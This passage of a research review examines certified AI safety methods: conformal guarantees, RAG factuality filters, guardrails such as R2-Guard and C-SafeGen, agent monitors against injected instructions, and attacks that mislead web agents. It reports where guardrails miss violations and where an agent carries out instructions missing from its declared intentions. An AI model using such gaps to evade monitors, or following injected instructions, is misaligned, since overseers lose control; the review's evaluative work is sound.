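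COLEP then calculates how far an attack within a given radius could move these corrected probabilities, and calibrates for the worst case. If the target is 90%, the resulting lists contain the true label at least 90% of the time under any attack within that radius. In tests on road signs, animals and everyday objects, an attack of radius 0.25 pushed ordinary conformal prediction below 90%, while COLEP stayed above it. COLEP could also certify a higher worst-case rate than an earlier method, RSCP, at all three radii tested, and its advantage was clearest at the largest, 0.5. Larger changes, such as a big sticker on a sign, could fall outside the guarantee. Someone also has to write the rules, 28 for the road signs and 187 for the animals.

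*Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) addresses false calibration data. Several hospitals, for example, might calibrate a shared model by each sending a summary of the model's errors instead of patient records. A hospital that sends false figures can invalidate the guarantee for all of them. The paper's method, Rob-FCP, turns each summary into a histogram, measures its distance from its nearest neighbours, and excludes the participants whose histograms are the most isolated.

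Rob-FCP's guarantee requires dishonest participants to be a minority. If the honest participants also have plenty of data, the lists include the true label at close to the target rate. The bound weakens as the dishonest share approaches one half and as the honest participants' errors differ more from one another. A dishonest participant can still escape detection by sending figures close to the honest ones, but such figures can do only limited damage. Rob-FCP also needs to know how many participants are honest, and the paper includes a way to estimate this number.

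### Later guarantees for RAG

Later work on RAG has mostly moved from scoring whole answers to checking individual claims. One popular method, conformal factuality, splits an answer into claims, scores each on how well the evidence supports it, and deletes those below a calibrated cut-off. If the target is 90%, at least 90% of answers should have no false claims left.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on biographies, mathematics problems and search-engine questions. An empty answer counts as fully factual, and the filter often left little or nothing useful at strict factuality targets. The guarantee failed when the team calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and applied the cut-off to a smaller model's claims. The shortfall was especially large for mathematics.

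Plausible false claims caused a similar problem. When the team replaced some true claims in the test answers with convincing errors, factuality fell well below the target. Adding enough such errors to the calibration set restored factuality, but the filter then returned many more empty answers. Every question came with suitable reference material, so retrieval mistakes did not cause these failures.

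*CGRiC*, a 2026 method, aims to keep more of each answer. It maps how the claims depend on one another, combines their risk limits into one for the whole answer, and repairs the doubtful claims if that limit is too high. It refused to answer 31% less often than methods that accept or reject an answer as a whole. *URAG* (2026) uses conformal prediction to compare RAG systems on multiple-choice questions, and treats a longer list of possible answers as a sign of more uncertainty.

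Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, used conformal prediction to keep only passages that probably came from the right source. This improved answers by up to 6% on some datasets. But conformal prediction's guarantee did not hold in general, because it requires exchangeability, which depended on how the retriever was set up.

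*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) cites C-RAG among earlier work and has a more modest goal. For each claim, its method returns one set of passages that may support the claim and another set that may contradict it. If the retrieved passages include real support, the supporting set should contain at least one such passage at the chosen rate. The same applies to contradiction. One test claim was that there had been fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on a certain date. Two versions of the same Wikipedia paragraph gave 40,625 and 40,627, and the method put the first in the supporting set and the second in the contradicting set.

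The rates were close to their targets on the main benchmark. On FEVER, another benchmark, the method found a contradicting passage 67.3% of the time when the target was 80%, although the calibration and test claims came from the same dataset. Shuffling the claims reduced the shortfall for supporting passages, which suggests that the calibration and test claims had differed because of their order in the dataset.

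Jenkins and Cardei also ran a small trial of a complete system, in which a model's answers yielded 194 claims. The search found no supporting passage for 176 of them, so the guarantee of finding support did not apply to those claims. For 17 of the other 18, the method included a supporting passage. But it also labelled more than half of the unsupported claims as supported, and it did not abstain on any of the 142 claims for which the search had found no evidence for or against.

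## R2-Guard and later guardrails: checking outputs against rules

C-RAG estimates how badly a system errs but does not change its answers, whereas guardrails decide which text gets through. Most guardrails learn from labelled examples and score each kind of harm separately, such as "self-harm", "self-harm intent" and "self-harm instructions". Kang and Li (2025), in *R2-Guard*, argue that this ignores useful knowledge about how the categories relate. A text that expresses an intent to self-harm is also about self-harm, so the two scores should affect each other. Without that link, a guardrail can miss a text that looks mildly suspicious in several categories but not alarming in any single one.

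### How R2-Guard combines detectors and rules

R2-Guard has two parts, like the earlier COLEP. Existing detectors first estimate the probability that a text falls into each category of harm, and the probability that the overall label "unsafe" applies. Weighted rules then connect these probabilities. Direct rules link a category to the label, as in "self-harm implies unsafe", and indirect rules link two categories, as in "self-harm intent implies self-harm".

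The program considers every combination of yes and no answers and gives each one a score:

score = probability of the combination according to the detectors × e^(total weight of the rules it obeys)

The final probability of "unsafe" is the total score of the combinations in which the text is unsafe, divided by the total score of all combinations.

In an invented example with one harm category, the detectors give the category a probability of 0.6 and "unsafe" a probability of 0.4. The rule "this harm implies unsafe" has a weight of 2, and e² is about 7.39. The category and "unsafe" can each be true or false, so there are four cases.

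| Harm present? | Unsafe? | Probability from detectors | Rule obeyed? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | Yes | 1.77 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | Yes | 1.18 |
| Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | No | 0.36 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | Yes | 1.77 |

The two unsafe cases add up to 2.95 and all four to 5.08, so the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.4 to 0.58. The detectors' scores had made the third case, in which the text contains the harm but is safe, the most likely, and the rule makes it much less likely. Even an enormous weight could do no more than eliminate that case, which would give 0.40/0.64, or about 0.63.

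The number of cases doubles with every added category. A faster version of R2-Guard therefore groups related categories and works through one group at a time. It took about 6 milliseconds per text, compared with 112 for the full calculation, and was just as accurate.

The weights can come from labelled texts or simulated scores, and their exact values matter little. On one dataset, fixed weights anywhere from 5 to 1,000 worked about as well as learned ones.

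### Results and cost

Kang and Li compared R2-Guard with eleven other guardrails on six datasets. Five were existing collections of safe and unsafe texts. Kang and Li built the sixth, TwinSafety, from pairs of texts that differ by a few words. In one pair, the first question is where to find the chemical formula of cocaine, and the second is where to find cocaine.

The table shows selected results, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every unsafe text scores higher than every safe one.

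| Guardrail | Average of six datasets | ToxicChat | TwinSafety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.733 | 0.617 | 0.607 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.745 | 0.654 | 0.657 |
| LlamaGuard | 0.772 | 0.698 | 0.737 |
| Aegis (permissive version) | 0.831 | 0.762 | 0.773 |
| Highest score from any detector | 0.833 | 0.887 | 0.642 |
| R2-Guard | 0.882 | 0.910 | 0.780 |

The paper's abstract highlights a gain of 30.4% over LlamaGuard on ToxicChat, a set of conversations with chatbots. But LlamaGuard is one of the five detectors that R2-Guard combines, so R2-Guard should beat it. The fifth row is a fairer comparison because it uses the same detectors without the rules, and R2-Guard's average gain over it is 0.049. On TwinSafety, R2-Guard barely beats Aegis, another of its detectors.

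Most of the gain came from the indirect rules, which raised the average from 0.841 with direct rules alone to 0.882. They probably help by reducing double counting. Suppose the detectors for "self-harm intent" and "self-harm" both give 0.3, and "unsafe" also starts at 0.3. Two direct rules of weight 5 raise the "unsafe" score to 0.47, as if the two detector scores were separate warnings. Adding the rule that intent implies self-harm lowers it to 0.41, because the warnings overlap.

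R2-Guard also did well against jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request. It flagged at least 94% of requests with automatically generated disguises, including some tuned against a smaller copy of R2-Guard. It did worse against two methods that reword the request, flagging only about 58% and 37%. Kang and Li point out that some reworded requests had become less harmful, such as one in which "gun" had turned into "water gun". The test set contained only harmful requests, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

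The rules add little delay. R2-Guard took 1.35 seconds per text, compared with 1.34 for LlamaGuard alone. The total is barely longer than the slowest detector's time, so the detectors apparently ran in parallel, which still requires enough compute to run all of them. A lighter set of detectors cut the time to 0.4 seconds and still beat both LlamaGuard and OpenAI's service on the three datasets tested.

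### Who writes the rules?

Kang and Li wrote the 52 rules themselves, 35 direct and 17 indirect. They acknowledge that this takes effort but note that ordinary guardrails also require human work to label training data. Written rules have the advantage that anyone can read and dispute them.

Several of the rules are open to dispute. Two direct rules make profanity unsafe, which many adult services would reject. One indirect rule states that a text about self-harm is not sexual, yet the paper's main illustration is a passage about a woman who wakes up naked beside a stranger and wants to hurt herself. R2-Guard can still flag such a text because the rules are not absolute, and in the illustration it raises the "unsafe" score from 0.48 to about 0.64. None of the indirect rules connects detectors from different companies, so if the self-harm detectors from OpenAI, LlamaGuard and Aegis all react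 to the same phrase, they still count as separate warnings.

Rules cannot make up for detectors that all miss the problem. If every category and the "unsafe" label get a probability of 0.01, the 35 direct rules together raise the probability of "unsafe" only to about 0.014. Kang and Li show that R2-Guard can add a new category of harm without retraining the rest, but only once somebody supplies a detector for it. For harms that nobody has listed, they suggest sending unfamiliar texts to a person, but they did not test this.

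Other researchers have tried to avoid hand-written rules. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained GuardReasoner, a guardrail, on 127,000 examples with written-out reasoning so that it explains its verdicts. Their largest model scored about 21% higher than Llama Guard 3 on average across 13 benchmarks. Readers can check each explanation, but they have no fixed list of rules to inspect or edit.

### C-SafeGen: checking an answer while the model writes it

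A guardrail that waits for the complete answer can only accept it or reject it. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, describe a system that intervenes earlier:

- The model writes until it reaches the likely end of a claim, usually a full stop or a new line.
- A guardrail scores the text so far. If "safe" does not lead the most likely harm category by a chosen margin, the program deletes the last claim and the model writes another.
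- If the model gets stuck, the program adds random changes to its working memory to produce more varied attempts.

For example, a text that scores 0.7 for "safe" and 0.2 for "violence" passes with a margin of 0.3 but goes back for revision with a margin of 0.6.

According to one theorem in the paper, C-SafeGen without the random changes gives the same mix of answers as writing complete answers until one passes the guardrail. This is not true in general. Suppose the model picks opening A or B with equal probability and both pass, but 10% of continuations pass after A and 90% pass after B. Writing complete answers until one passes would produce A in 10% of cases. C-SafeGen produces A in 50% of cases, because it rewrites only the latest claim and so keeps whichever opening came first. The final answers still pass the guardrail, but more of them start with openings whose continuations often fail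 it.

The limit on risk relies on C-RAG's formula rather than that theorem. Its risk function is the guardrail's probability that an answer is unsafe. Like C-RAG's limit, it covers only the average risk, and only for requests from the same source as the calibration data.

The limit depends most on the judge. For example, if 80 of 1,000 answers are harmful, a judge might give 30 of those 80 a risk of 1 and every other answer a risk of 0. The average risk would then be 0.03, although 8% of the answers are harmful.

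C-SafeGen makes the model rewrite each claim until it passes a guardrail, and in the default set-up the same guardrail also judges the results. The harm that remains will therefore tend to be the kind the guardrail cannot detect. In the main tests, on harmful requests with added jailbreak text, C-SafeGen had the lowest risk of the six methods, but it had an advantage over methods that didn't use the guardrail during writing. A separate judge or human ratings would have made a stronger test.

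The limits held in these tests. C-SafeGen took under 5 seconds per request, compared with more than 40 for writing ten answers and choosing the safest. The experiments measured risk and time but not whether the answers were useful, and a model that refused every request would also have a very low risk.

The NeurIPS abstract for *C-SafeGen* also describes a version for requests that arrive one after another, which can bring the risk to any chosen level in the long run. This guarantee does not limit how much harm occurs before then. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also checks text sentence by sentence, but it runs alongside the model so that the user does not have to wait for the whole answer.

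### How guardrails do against written policies

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails against more than 1,000 rules from over 150 real policies, including company codes of conduct, professional guidelines and laws. Language models with weak safety training wrote examples that broke a given rule. The team then had these rewritten as harmless examples on the same topic, which makes it hard for a guardrail to succeed by reacting to keywords.

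The table shows the percentage of violations that six of the guardrails caught in five areas.

| Guardrail | Messaging | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 12.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 22.7 | 51.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49.4 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 7.5 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4o used as a guardrail | 78.1 | 75.6 | 55.7 | 33.1 | 90.2 |
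| WildGuard | 85.1 | 77.1 | 63.8 | 50.3 | 86.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 81.6 | 86.0 | 74.3 | 54.6 | 90.0 |

ShieldGemma 9B, the judge in C-SafeGen's main comparison, caught 1% of the finance violations. A bank that used it to certify a chatbot could therefore get a very low limit on the chatbot's risk even though the judge missed nearly every violation.

Catching more violations can also mean blocking more harmless text. Poly-Guard reports an F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Assuming safe and unsafe examples were equally common, Granite Guardian's F1 scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless finance texts but nearly half of harmless messages. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 did no better than chance, catching about half of the violations in every area and raising about as many false alarms.

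Newer guardrails were not always better. Llama Guard 2 caught 60% of violations of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, but version 3 caught 25% and version 4 only 3%. Their results on messaging improved over the same versions. A company that upgrades its guardrail therefore needs to retest it against its own policy.

These results are partly due to testing guardrails on violations they weren't designed to detect. The product that scored zero in finance was built to detect hate, violence and sexual content rather than insider trading, and it may still be useful for its original purpose. The examples also came from language models, and real violations may look different. Still, companies do use general guardrails in specialised products, and the tests show that some would add little protection there. Optimised attacks also weakened all 19 guardrails.

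### From text to actions

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found more evidence in *StepGuard* that text guardrails struggle with agents, as Llama Guard 3 did with injected instructions. They gave three text guardrails complete records of agents' actions from three benchmarks. The guardrails judged 46.5% to 58.3% of the records correctly on average, compared with 56% to 76% for four guardrails designed for agents.

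The text guardrails did much better when the harm was visible in the request. On a benchmark of single actions that includes openly harmful tasks, they had F1 scores of 77 to 82 out of 100. On another, based on AgentDojo, where the danger usually comes from instructions hidden in the data, they scored 0, 10 and 26.

StepGuard is a small model that checks each action before the agent carries it out. It learned from pairs of records with the same history but a different next step, one safe and one unsafe, so it could not simply treat certain tools as dangerous. Its accuracy on complete records averaged 83% across three benchmarks, the same as GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 did better on two of them, and Zheng and colleagues had used the list of risks from the third, ATBench, to generate StepGuard's training data. In live tests, StepGuard reduced successful attacks by 77%, but it also lowered the share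 of ordinary tasks completed by 2.8 percentage points.

IntentGuard, which traces the instructions an agent plans to follow, also did well on AgentDojo, where it cut the strongest attack's success rate against Qwen3-32B from 72% to 9%. A rival method that asks a language model to filter out suspicious text only cut it to 66%. IntentGuard raised no false alarms on harmless tasks, and it reduced usefulness in only one of the four combinations of model and benchmark, from 84% to 81%.

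Because IntentGuard relies on the model's own list of its intentions, Kang and colleagues compared that list with what the agent did under attack:

| | Listed | Not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out | 19.3% | 10.9% |
| Not carried out | 5.3% | 64.5% |

They describe the list as unfaithful for only 10.9% of instructions. But the agent carried out just 30.2% of all instructions, so more than a third of those it followed were missing from its list. Some of these came from the user and were harmless, but IntentGuard cannot trace an attacker's instruction that is missing from the list.

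The method also treats every instruction from an untrusted source as malicious. If a user wants an agent to complete a to-do list from an email, the user has to mark that email as trusted, and the method then won't block malicious instructions from an attacker who can alter it.

### What a guardrail can guarantee

Some policies can be enforced without judgement. *What Can Be Enforced?* gives the example of an assistant that must never send one person more than a fixed sum per day, and must send nothing after the user withdraws permission. An ordinary program can enforce both rules exactly if it sees every action and has a reliable clock. A third rule, against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, requires a judge, human or automated, to recognise personal information, so the judge's mistakes limit any guarantee.

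Even a perfect judge could not enforce every policy. For example, a rule might require that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. When the agent proposes a payment, there is no way to tell whether the confirmation will come. If the guardrail allows the payment, it cannot reverse it later, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have obeyed the rule.

Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. An agent that cannot send a file by email may try to upload it instead, and that attempt would not appear in records of agents working without a guardrail. The paper proves that such records are not enough, in general, to predict how safe and useful an agent will be with a guardrail. StepGuard's live tests are therefore better evidence than its scores on finished records.

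A conformal guarantee can hold against an attacker who makes limited changes to the judge's input, but only if the guardrail leaves a margin for those changes.

Two attack papers on Kang's publication list show why safety claims need to allow for such an attacker. DiffAttack (2023) broke image classifiers that used an image generator to clean tampered pictures, so a defence that survives older attacks may still fail against one designed to beat it. AdvWeb (2024), published in 2025 as AdvAgent, misled web-browsing agents without access to the inner workings of their models, so keeping those workings secret is not enough to make an agent safe.
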